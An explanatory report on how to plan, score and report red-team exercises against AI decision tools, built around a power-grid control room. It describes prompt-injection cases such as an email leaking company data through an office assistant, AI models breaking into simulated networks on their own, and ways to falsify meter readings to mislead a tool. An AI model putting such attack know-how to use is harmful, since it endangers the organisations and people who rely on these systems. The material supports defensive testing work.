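A CVE entry works best for a flaw that a product either has or does not have, and that an update can remove. Many weaknesses in models are a matter of degree. In the log-reading experiment, for example, the best defence made false claims of authority succeed much less often, but some still worked. It is hard to say at what success rate such a weakness becomes a vulnerability, or when the supplier has fixed it. Hidden instructions also threaten most products built on language models, while a CVE entry normally names particular products.

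Some AI flaws do receive CVE numbers. CVE-2025-32711, also called EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. The CVE number covers only this flaw, not indirect prompt injection in general, so a company can learn little from the fix about whether other hidden instructions will work.

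#### Victims may not know, or may not say

Binance knew it had been robbed because money was missing, but a grid operator who loses a line after accepting a manipulated recommendation may blame a storm, a faulty sensor or the tool's ordinary errors. Even a careful investigation may fail to identify the attack if the company did not save the measurements the tool received and the model it used that day.

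People who suspect an attack may have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that an engineer infected during a fake job interview can't report it without admitting to job hunting on a work laptop. Segal does not suggest that this happened at Binance, but the incentive to keep quiet would exist at any company. The suggested remedy is to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. The same promise would help in a control room, where operators may hesitate to admit that they followed bad advice.

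Companies also stop attacks that the public never hears about. Binance reported that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but the figure became widely known only because another attack succeeded.

#### Military cases are classified

The US military has a strong reason to hide how anyone has deceived its AI systems, since the details would help the next attacker. The Pentagon's test office and DARPA both restrict public information about their exercises, so civilian testers cannot tell whether attacks on military AI are rare or secret. The best public indication that they are rare is DARPA's statement that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, but it describes the situation before SABER's exercises.

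### Attacks that use AI

Attacks that use AI against ordinary systems are much better documented than attacks on AI systems. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. According to the security blog Hermes Codex, version 19 of ATT&CK added techniques and campaigns in which attackers used AI in live operations.

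Manipulation of a decision tool can be harder to detect than a break-in carried out with the help of an AI model. In such a break-in, the company running the model can see the attacker's requests, and the victim finds the usual traces of an intrusion. The main trace of a manipulated decision tool may be a wrong answer that looks like any other wrong answer.

Reports of "AI attacks" often combine attacks that use AI with attacks on AI systems, which makes the record of attacks on AI seem larger than it is. A deceptive email written by a chatbot, for example, uses AI but does not attack the grid tool.

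#### How fast attackers' ability is changing

Reports of past attacks can also understate attackers' current abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures these abilities on cyber ranges, where an AI model tries to break into a simulated network without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

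The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all 12 runs against a network with no intended route in. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, which would still be very high for such a network.

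The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An intruder using the public version against a company with alert defenders would probably do worse, although no range result shows how much worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thinks the result is serious enough that organisations must reassess their resilience.

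AI capabilities have also grown faster than forecast. The institute estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

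Safeguards on the leading models may give defenders only limited time. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and try to remove its safeguards. In its 2025 evaluations, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and it later measured a smaller gap. It cautions that the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

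For the grid company, the institute's range results make it more plausible that an intruder with little money or skill could complete the first half of the attack, which is reaching the network that carries the measurements. The ranges don't test whether the intruder could then choose false measurements that the tool would misread and the operators would believe, though an AI model might help with that too.

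### The case that the existing record is enough

Some security specialists would say that testers are worrying about the wrong gap. Attackers generally use the easiest method that works, and so far that has usually meant stolen passwords, infected downloads and badly set permissions. If so, a red team that knows ATT&CK and CVE already has most of what it needs, and testing exotic attacks against models takes time away from defending the network.

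The documented cases support much of this view. Segal explained nearly every step of the Binance theft without any AI-specific method. Pentagon red teams disrupted missions with attacks that the test office called relatively simple. Attackers have also exploited AI software through conventional flaws. In May 2025, CISA added CVE-2025-3248 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. This flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, let outsiders run their own code on a server without logging in.

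According to CyberDefenders, only two of the 16 tactics in ATLAS are specific to AI. One covers the attacker's access to the model, which can range from sending queries to holding a complete copy. The other covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to develop an attack on. The remaining 14 are aims that an attacker might have on any network.

But the argument relies on a record that overrepresents attacks people can see. Suppose companies suffer 80 ordinary intrusions and 20 silent manipulations of AI tools. If they recognise and report half of the intrusions but only one manipulation in twenty, the record will contain 40 intrusions and one manipulation. Manipulations would then be about 2% of the recorded cases but 20% of the real ones. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, so the small number of recorded manipulations is weak evidence that they are rare.

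The existing record also covers too little of an attack to support a test of operational control. It contains good evidence of how an intruder could get into the grid company's network and reach the measurements, but hardly any evidence of which measurements the intruder would then change, how the model would respond, or whether an operator would notice. A red team exercise that ended with the break-in would be realistic, but it would leave out the operators.

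## How to choose attacks when the record is thin

When the threat record has no cases to copy, planners can work back from the harm they fear, assume the intruder is already inside the network, systematically test combinations of conditions, or let the red team improvise. Each method misses something that another can catch, so a good exercise uses more than one.

### Start from the losses

STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) starts with the outcomes an organisation cannot accept and works back to the actions that could cause them. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, adapted it from a method for preventing accidents. They wanted analysts to focus less on threats and more on the system features that let a threat cause a loss.

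| Step | In the control room |
|---|---|
| Name the losses | The district with two hospitals loses power |
| Name the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in bad enough conditions | The district depends on one heavily loaded line |
| Draw the control structure: who commands what, and what information comes back | Meters report to the tool; the tool advises the operator; the operator commands the switches |
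| Find the unsafe control actions | The operator opens a switch and overloads the district's last line |
| Find the scenarios that lead to those actions | False readings make the line look lightly loaded, so the tool recommends the action and the operator sees no reason to refuse |

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. An operator may give a harmful order, fail to give a necessary one, give an order at the wrong time, or end an action too soon or too late. Planners who think only of harmful orders would overlook an attack that delays a correct recommendation until the line has failed.

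The method suits decision tools because it includes human operators and does not assume that a failure requires a broken part. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Every part worked as designed, but the software registered the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. An intruder who falsifies measurements can cause the same kind of failure on purpose.

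STPA-Sec also needs no record of past threats. Yu et al. (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, point out that methods based on known threats work less well for new systems with little history and may miss new kinds of attack. But they criticise STPA-Sec for neglecting confidentiality and giving analysts little guidance on deliberate attacks. In the control room, an intruder who only copies the model changes no switching action, so the analysis could easily miss the theft.

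The quality of the analysis depends on who takes part. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) advertise that using the method on data centre security saved time ("2 days vs 2 months"). They also say they needed subject experts to get the details right and a facilitator to depart far from the standard process.

#### The 2026 wargame

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a US defence-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, tried the method on both sides of a wargame. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an imagined drone swarm that guards a military base. One person supervises the swarm through an AI agent, and an image recognition model scans for intruders.

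The blue team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose defences. The red team did not know the design, so it worked out what any such system would have to do, such as plan a route, avoid obstacles and report what it detected. The blue team's design included all five responsibilities that the red team identified. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the blue team put loss of life first and the red team put loss of sensitive information first. The red team also found one hazard that the blue team missed, a drone that nobody can control.

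Three of the attacks had the same aim, which was to stop a drone from raising an alert about an unidentified person:

- The red team disguised its soldiers as friendly forces. This failed because the blue team had planned to mark its own forces with machine-readable tags.
- It put printed patterns on its soldiers to hide them from the image recognition model. The blue team had considered countermeasures, but nobody could say whether they would work without a practical test.
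- It created ambiguous signs of activity elsewhere. The drone was designed to investigate such signs, so it left its route and missed the real intruders. The blue team had no defence, and the attack succeeded.

The last attack required no knowledge of machine learning and didn't involve fooling a model. A red team that tested only the image recognition would probably not have thought of it.

The red team proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of the 21 (52%). Ten of the 21 (48%) succeeded at least partly, three of them fully.

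These percentages don't estimate how often attacks on drones work. The teams seem to have judged the outcomes by discussion, which is why the printed patterns had no result. No other pair of teams played without STPA-Sec, so we can't tell from the game whether the method found more attacks than an ordinary planning meeting would have. The blue team missed more than half of the attacks, though Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables blue teams to anticipate them. They report no test with real operators, although one attack was to overwhelm the supervisor with alerts from several drones. Such a game is better used to sort attacks into those that discussion can settle and those that need a practical test.

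### Assume that the attacker has access

Planners can also skip the break-in by granting the red team a stated position, usually with a white card, and testing what follows. Ordinary intrusions are well documented, so planners can check that real attackers have reached similar positions, then devote the exercise to the part of the attack that has little precedent.

OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit group for software security, applies the idea to AI agents that operate other software. It tells testers to send crafted requests directly to the layer that checks the agent's actions, without first tricking the language model into making them. If that layer accepts a forbidden request, the system is depending on the model not to make one. The grid company could do the same by writing false readings directly into the tool's live feed.

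The grant has to state precisely what the intruder can read and change, how much the intruder knows about the model, and how long the access lasts. "Insider access" is too vague, because it could mean one contractor's account or control of every measurement.

A red team often does best to start with little access and add more until the attack causes harm. Suppose operators always notice false readings from one substation because the flows no longer balance. If the red team can alter readings from two neighbouring substations, it can make the false readings balance, and the operators order a harmful switching action. The company learns to keep those two substations on separate connections, so that one stolen account cannot alter both.

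Giving the red team extensive access can make the test pointless. A red team that controls every reading, telephone line and screen will deceive any operator, so the result can't be used to judge the tool or the training. Granting access also leaves out the traces of a break-in that might have alerted the operators.

### Cover the conditions systematically

An attack may work only under certain conditions, and planners tend to test the conditions they already worry about. *Combinatorial testing* counters this by choosing a small set of runs that covers every combination of values within each small group of settings. DoD Manual 5000.101 lists it among the scientific methods that US operational tests of AI should draw on.

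Suppose the grid company wants to vary four levels of access, five targets, three operator states and three workloads. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations, far too many for an exercise with real shifts. If the company only requires every *pair* of settings to appear in at least one run, it needs at least 20 runs, because there are 20 pairs of access level and target and each run can include only one.

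Twenty runs are also enough, as the plan below shows. Each cell represents one run and gives the operators' state and the workload. "Told" means the white cell has told the operators that the tool is compromised, and "warned" means they have heard only a vague warning.

| Target | Outsider | Near-insider | Insider | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | Unwarned, quiet | Warned, storm | Told, normal | Unwarned, quiet |
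| Live feed | Warned, normal | Told, quiet | Unwarned, storm | Warned, normal |
| Stored data | Told, storm | Unwarned, normal | Warned, quiet | Told, storm |
| Model | Unwarned, quiet | Warned, storm | Told, normal | Unwarned, quiet |
| Display | Warned, normal | Told, quiet | Unwarned, storm | Warned, normal |

The 20 runs pair every operator state with each workload, each target and each level of access, but they can miss a failure that depends on three or more settings. For example, a near-insider attacks the live feed only once, on a quiet shift whose operators already know the tool is compromised. If that attack works only on unwarned operators during a storm, the runs will not reveal it. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 60 runs.

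*M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, explains that the guarantee also depends on how planners divide the conditions. If the company treated operator state and workload as a single factor with nine settings, covering every pair would take at least 45 runs instead of 20. The 45-run plan would test each target under all nine combinations of state and workload, which the 20-run plan does not.

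Some combinations may be impossible, such as an attack on stored data by an outsider who can never reach it. Planners have to remove these and make sure the remaining runs still cover all the possible pairs. Free tools such as ACTS and PICT can generate a plan. The order of the runs also matters if the exercise might end early. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that testers often use ordered sequences when they can run only part of a plan. When the runs involve people, the order also has to allow for what each shift learns.

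Coverage measures how thoroughly testers varied the conditions they listed. It does not measure the quality of the attacks or account for conditions nobody listed. One run per cell is weak evidence, because the same operators might have noticed the attack on another day. *M³-Test* cites research in which tests that covered more of a model's internal activity did not reliably find more defects, and it therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes. The grid company should do the same, and repeat any run that came close to causing harm.

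### Let the red team adapt

A red team that can change its plan may exploit something nobody expected, such as an operator who silences an alarm because it sounds too often. A team following a fixed plan would just carry on with the next run. Attacking freely is also closest to what a real intruder does.

A red team's results depend heavily on the attackers' skill, time and equipment. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe manual red teaming as slow, expensive and inconsistent, and see automation as a way to test more often. OpenAI has built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in language models, according to *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

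AI agents can try many more variations than people can, but a person still has to decide what the agents should look for. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* makes this point about automated tools generally, and adds that prompt-based tools can test only certain kinds of input. For example, an agent that only writes hostile text will not discover that false meter readings deceive the grid tool.

#### Who should be on the team

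A 2025 SEI comparison of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming suggests that many red teams have only half the necessary skills (summarised in Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*). All of the AI papers and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported planning with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software.

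Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, because papers about AI red teaming focus on attacks on AI and researchers may leave out routine preparation. But the gap is consistent with other criticisms that Sinha and colleagues collect, including that AI red teams often fail to say which attacker they are imitating and rely on research code that nobody maintains.

For a decision tool inside a company's network, a joint team of AI and cybersecurity specialists is clearly better, because an intruder has to get in, alter the data and predict how the model will respond. Some people want AI red teaming and cybersecurity to merge altogether. Opponents reply that AI differs so much from other software that the rules of cybersecurity would hold AI red teaming back during a period of rapid change. That objection may be fair when the aim is to find out whether a chatbot upsets vulnerable users.

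#### How instructions shape the findings

Even a red team that is free to choose its own attacks works from instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 examples of AI red teaming, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some didn't define a harmful response.

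The researchers then tested the effect of instructions by simulation. They took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each one for three types of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy), naming each harm at three levels of precision, from broad to very precise. This gave 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them on five language models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable responses.

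| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with definitions of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The results differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. Very precise instructions worked best for psychological harm and worst for the other two types. On the largest model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm", but 5.3% when they specified something like making the poison ricin. The rate probably fell because the model was better guarded against such requests.

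On average, changing the type of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the instructions that produced it.

The findings about examples and definitions are less certain. The researchers used the five original sets without adding or removing these features, so other differences between the sets may explain the results. The features in the table accounted for only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. No human red teamers took part, and every target was a language model, so the results do not show that a medium-length briefing will spoil an exercise in a control room.

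Still, Feffer and colleagues' general warning is sound: "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". A red team told to make the grid tool recommend a dangerous action has little reason to try delaying the tool's good recommendations. The company could give one group of attackers a specific loss to cause and another a broad brief, then compare what they find.

Tools restrict a red team in a similar way. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design Threat Models and Tools* compares this to testing a bank's security. Lockpicks help a tester who is examining the doors, but they arouse suspicion if the tester is trying to talk their way past the staff.

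The grid company could combine all four methods in one exercise. It would choose targets from the analysis of losses, grant access with white cards, work through the 20 runs, and let the red team attack freely for the last few days. It should count those free attacks separately, because a red team that changes its approach after each failure is no longer repeating the same trial.

### What failed attacks allow testers to claim

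Suppose the red team makes 30 independent attempts to get an operator to order a harmful switching action, and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 9.5%, there would be only a 5% chance of 30 failures in a row (0.905³⁰). The testers can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on the success rate. After *n* failures and no successes, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

or roughly 3 divided by *n* when *n* is large. For 300 failures it is about 1%. A single success in 30 attempts would raise the bound from 9.5% to about 15%.

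The formula requires independent attempts. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating one attack 300 times provides no more information than trying it once. If the red team tries ten slight variations on each of 30 ideas, and the variations nearly always fail together, the bound is closer to 9.5% than to 1%. Attempts during one shift are not independent either, because operators who catch the first attack will be looking for the next.

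The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the tested ones. If five of 1,000 possible attacks on the grid tool always work and the rest never do, a red team that picks 300 times at random, with repeats allowed, has a 22% chance of missing all five (0.995³⁰⁰). It would then report an upper bound of 1%. That is correct for random attacks, which succeed only 0.5% of the time, but an intruder who has found one of the five will succeed every time.

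#### Why there is no probability of compromise

Managers will want to know how likely someone is to compromise the tool next year. That depends on how likely anyone is to try, whether the attacker would get the access that the white card granted, which attacks they would choose, and how many attempts they could make before someone stopped them. The exercise provides evidence only of how well certain attacks work from a given position. The threat record is too thin to supply the rest, and the tool may have changed by next year.

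Leveson and Thomas object more broadly to calculations of this kind, arguing that probabilities of failure assume random events and that neither software nor people meet that assumption. Their argument is right about attackers, who choose the moment when an error is most likely and change their method when it stops working, but it goes too far for operators, whose rate of ordinary errors may be fairly steady over hundreds of shifts.

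A company could still use experts' guesses for the missing numbers. This may help it choose between two defences if the same one does better across the whole range of plausible guesses. The result would not be a measured probability, because it would come mostly from the guesses.

#### What testers can still say

A successful attack supports a stronger claim than any number of failed ones because it proves that the attack can work on that version of the tool, with that access and those operators. One success justifies a repair if the possible loss is serious, even though it gives only a rough idea of how often the attack would work.

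Testers can also compare results before and after a repair. If an attack succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts before the repair and in none of 30 comparable attempts afterwards, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second set should include some new attacks of the same kind, since the engineers may have blocked only the exact readings the red team used the first time.

Failed attacks support a narrower claim, and the report has to state the conditions under which it holds. The grid company might say: "A red team with one contractor's account made 30 independent attempts to falsify live readings from one substation. No operator ordered a harmful action. The success rate for attacks of this kind on this version of the tool is probably below 10%. We did not test altered training data or access to more than one substation." OWASP recommends setting minimum coverage before the test and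 reporting untested threats as findings.

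## How results are reported and used

To claim that 30 attacks failed, the grid company needs a record of all 30, along with the version of the tool, the red team's access and the shifts on duty. The engineers who repair the tool and the managers who decide whether to keep it probably missed most of the exercise, so they depend on the written report.

### The minimum record

The interim cyber guidebook from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, lists the minimum data that testers must deliver within 30 days. The rule applies to US defence tests, but civilian organisations need the same information.

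| What testers record | In the control room |
|---|---|
| Configuration as tested | Software versions, accounts and connections on the day |
| Every attempt, including failures | All 30 attempts to falsify readings, with dates and shifts |
| Cause of each success | A contractor's account that could write to the data store |
| Mission effects | Which district lost power in the exercise, and for how long |
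| White cards | The account that the white cell gave the red team; the simulated blackout |
| Limitations | No night shifts took part |

Failed attempts are the easiest thing to leave out of a red team's report. A team that reports three successes may have made four attempts or four hundred, and the tool's owner should respond differently in each case.

The European Union sets similar deadlines in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs the attack tests that designated financial firms must undergo. According to the unofficial guide DORA TLPT, the red team's report is due four weeks after the attacks end. The rules allow ten weeks for the defenders' report and a joint review of the attack by both sides. An exercise with a decision tool needs a similar review, because the red team knows what it changed but not what the operators saw.

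Thirty days is reasonable for a full report, but the red team should tell the white cell immediately about any weakness that a real intruder could already use. The white cell can then decide whether the repair has to start before the exercise ends.

A second group can check the scoring if it receives the data as well as the conclusions. OPTEVFOR, the US Navy's test organisation, shares its data in this way. The post-test process in its *Cyber Handbook* (2025) includes a board that scores the data, delivery of the data to DOT&E, and a review board.

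#### What an AI tool adds

Version numbers may be enough to describe the configuration of ordinary software, but testers of an AI tool also have to record which data the model learned from and whether it kept learning during the exercise. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, testers should also note the time of each run, since the model may change without a change in version number.

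For a language model, the report also has to record the prompts, including the standing instructions that the company gives it, and the settings, such as the one that controls how much its answers vary. Because the answers vary, a hidden instruction may fail twice and work the third time, so the report has to give the number of runs as well as the number of successes. Omitting the number of runs could lead to the kind of unfair comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues found in research on jailbreaks.

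The red team's instructions belong in the report too, since they affect what the team finds. If the company has to keep the wording secret, Feffer and colleagues recommend describing features of the instructions, which could include their length and whether they define harm.

Readers also need to know how much training the operators had and which fallback was available. Operators who recently took a security course may reject more bad advice than average. A fallback that worked with six people in the room may fail when only two are on duty at night.

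DOT&E also wants testers to measure workload, fatigue and frustration with properly designed surveys. Surveys suit these questions because only the operators know how tired they are. The white cell's time stamps are better evidence for detection and restoration.

### A vague finding and a useful one

Here is an invented finding of a kind that helps nobody:

> The red team manipulated the AI tool, and operators showed limited awareness of the attack. The risk is high. The company should harden the model and improve staff training.

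A useful version of the same finding might read:

| Finding 3 | Falsified readings from two substations |
|---|---|
| Result | On 4 of 12 shifts, an operator followed the tool's advice and ordered a switching action that would have blacked out the district with two hospitals. |
| Failed attempts | On 5 shifts the operator refused the advice, and on 3 the tool did not give it. Falsifying only one substation failed on all 6 shifts where the red team tried it. |
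| Version | Tool 4.2, with a model trained on data up to 1 March. The model did not learn during the exercise. |
| Access | One contractor's account, which the white cell granted. We did not test how hard it is to steal. |
| Cause | Both substations send readings through one server, and the account can write to it. The false flows balanced, so the tool's check passed. The operators' screen showed the same false readings. |
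| Operators | All had used the tool for at least a year, and nobody had warned them. The 5 who refused the advice had telephoned a substation. The 4 who accepted it had not. |
| Mission effect | A simulated blackout of 25 to 50 minutes, until operators restored supply by the written manual procedure. |
| Limits | Evening shifts only. With 12 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. |
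| Action | Engineers remove the account's write access by 12 May and separate the two connections by 30 June. Until a retest shows that the attack fails, operators telephone a substation before any switching in this district. |

The recommendation "Improve staff training" does not assign a task to anyone, and in July nobody could tell whether the company had carried it out. The detailed finding identifies a cause that engineers can remove and sets a deadline for checking. It also suggests a simple precaution, but results from nine operators cannot prove that the telephone call made the difference, and those who called may already have been more suspicious.

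Software can produce part of such a record automatically. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that logs every attack and turns the logs into findings. Each finding contains the attacker's best prompt, the model's response, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied, a severity rating and a link to the whole conversation. This is better evidence than many written reports provide. But severity depends on the score and the type of harmful goal, and the listed contents don't include what a user did with the model's response. An attack could therefore be rated more severe than one that cut power to the hospitals, even if operators rejected the model's response every time.

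### From a finding to a decision

Repair is the obvious response to a finding if engineers know the cause and can remove it at a reasonable cost. The finding should stay open until a retest shows that the attack no longer works and that the tool still helps when it is not under attack. For example, if engineers make a power-grid tool reject every unusual reading, the attack will fail, but the tool may become useless in a storm, when genuine readings are unusual too.

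Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problem. Without these steps, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They accept that an organisation need not fix everything its red team finds. A named manager should sign any decision to leave a weakness unfixed and give it an expiry date, because otherwise the decision will probably outlast the reasons for it.

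A finding may also change how people use the tool. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) states that test results should inform the people who plan a system's use as well as those who build it. For example, while the grid company waits for separate connections, it can restrict the tool to districts where a mistake would do less harm. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) mentions "task-based certifications", which would suit this approach if the company approved the tool only for named tasks. Software should enforce the restriction, because an operator with three lines close to overload may forget where it applies.

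Withdrawing a tool makes sense when operators do worse with it under attack than with their fallback, cannot tell when it is under attack, and could cause a loss too serious to risk before it is repaired. It also makes sense when nobody can find a version of the model that is known to be clean. Otherwise, withdrawal is often excessive, because attacks are rarely common enough for their harm to outweigh a useful tool's benefits. If the danger is confined to one district, restricting the tool there gives up much less of its benefit than withdrawing it everywhere.

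Before restricting or withdrawing a tool, the company has to check that its staff can sustain the extra manual work, because a fallback that worked for one evening may fail over three months.

### When to test again

A result applies to the version of the tool, the data and the people in the exercise. Changes that affect only the model need different tests from changes that affect only what operators see or do.

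| Change | New test |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the model, or the supplier replaces it | General accuracy, then every attack that succeeded or came close |
| Someone edits the prompts, settings or alarm thresholds | All recorded attacks, including those that the old settings stopped |
| The tool gets a new data source | Attacks through that source |
| The screen or the switching procedure changes | An exercise with operators |
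| The company cuts staff or changes the fallback | A shift without the tool |
| A new kind of attack succeeds against a similar tool | That attack |
| The tool's error rate drifts away from its baseline | A search for the cause, then the same tests as for a new model |

A company cannot hold a full exercise every time it retrains a model overnight, but it can record attacks and run them automatically against each new version before installing it. It then needs a full exercise when the model's answers get worse or the operators' work changes. Recorded attacks will miss weaknesses that only the new version has, so the red team still needs to try new attacks occasionally.

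The EU rules require designated financial firms to run a test at least every three years. For a tool whose model changes every month, a test every three years is far too infrequent to be the only check.

The contract should require the supplier to give notice of any change to the model. The company can also ask the tool the same set of questions each day and investigate if the answers vary more than usual. Majumdar and colleagues warn that many organisations monitor basic technical measures but miss gradual changes in a model's behaviour.

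### Criticism of AI red-team reports

Majumdar and colleagues criticise the narrow focus on models and the lack of agreement on what an exercise should cover and how to assess it. As a result, two red-team reports on the same tool may have almost nothing in common.

Sinha and colleagues criticise the relationship between the red team and the organisation that invites it. They argue that cybersecurity has a strong reporting culture and that AI red teaming has not yet shown the same commitment to coordination. They give both sides duties. The host, for instance, should keep the red team informed about the progress of disclosure. Without these updates, the red team cannot tell whether its finding led to a repair or was ignored.

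Both papers rely mainly on published work, and companies may report more thoroughly in private. But outsiders can judge only by the published record, so the criticism is fair for them.

Majumdar and colleagues propose standard forms for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and coordination centres that pass each report to everyone it concerns. A company could subscribe to reports about a particular model, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. The case for such centres is strong because one model may be used in many products. If the grid company keeps its finding to itself, another power company with the same tool remains exposed. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge, however, that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to AI, whose behaviour is less predictable.

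### How much to disclose

Full disclosure can help attackers. If the grid company published the exact readings that deceived its tool, anyone with access to a similar tool could try them. The usual compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and publishes after the repair. This works less well for weaknesses that nobody can fully repair, such as a language model's openness to hidden instructions, because waiting for a complete fix would mean never publishing. In those cases, the parties need to agree on a publication date.

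Most of what outsiders need to judge an exercise is of little use to an attacker:

| Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts and successes for each type of attack | The inputs that worked |
| Level of access granted to the red team | The account and the server |
| Whether real operators took part, and on how many shifts | Names, rotas and recordings |
| Share of serious findings repaired and retested | Details of those still open |

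Limitations are the hardest part of a red-team test to report. If a company discloses that it did not test altered training data, customers learn not to expect too much, but intruders also learn what has not been tested. The company can give the full list of limitations to its regulator and customers, and publish only that important gaps remain.

EU financial rules have a similar solution. According to DORA TLPT, the authority receives a summary of the findings and issues a formal attestation. The rules prescribe the attestation's contents, as shown in Springlex's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025), a copy of the legal text. Other authorities can use the attestation to accept the test without repeating it. However, the attestation confirms that the firm tested properly, not that it performed well, and anyone who relies on it has to trust the authority.

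#### The Pentagon's missing reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group that has since put copies online. Official access now requires a military access card (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified facts from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" (Responsible Statecraft, *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*).

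The argument has some merit, because many harmless facts can add up to a useful picture and AI makes it easy to combine them, but it is a poor justification for removing the links. The removal mainly inconvenienced the public. The reports had been openly available for years, so a foreign intelligence service could already have copied them, and on 17 August POGO could still open the files at their old addresses.

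The step may also be unlawful. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes a law that requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version with no restrictions on distribution. POGO cites a second law that requires the department to make such reports public. The secrecy does not prove that American weapons are bad, since an office may hide good results as well as bad ones, though one critic told Responsible Statecraft that it was "proof positive" of this.

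Civilian agencies face the same dispute. On 5 May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let government scientists test new AI models for security flaws before release. The department later removed the details from its website, according to a Reuters story carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

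### Reporting that there is not enough data

*Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, in DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 report, is a good example of a summary that shows the state of testing without describing an attack. It covers the systems that US Cyber Command is assembling for offensive and defensive operations, including a shared data platform, a training platform and tools for commanding cyber forces.

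DOT&E reports "insufficient data" to judge whether the whole architecture is effective, suitable for its users or able to keep working under cyberattack. Nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture in 2024 or 2025. Among its components, the training platform had regular tests, and the system for launching cyber operations had several tests of its resistance to attack.

DOT&E was right not to combine these partial results into a score, because separate tests could miss an intruder who enters through one component and does harm through another. "Insufficient data" is neither a pass nor a failure, and readers should not infer either from it. The summary would be more useful if it gave the number of tests and what they found, because readers cannot tell how far short the evidence falls.

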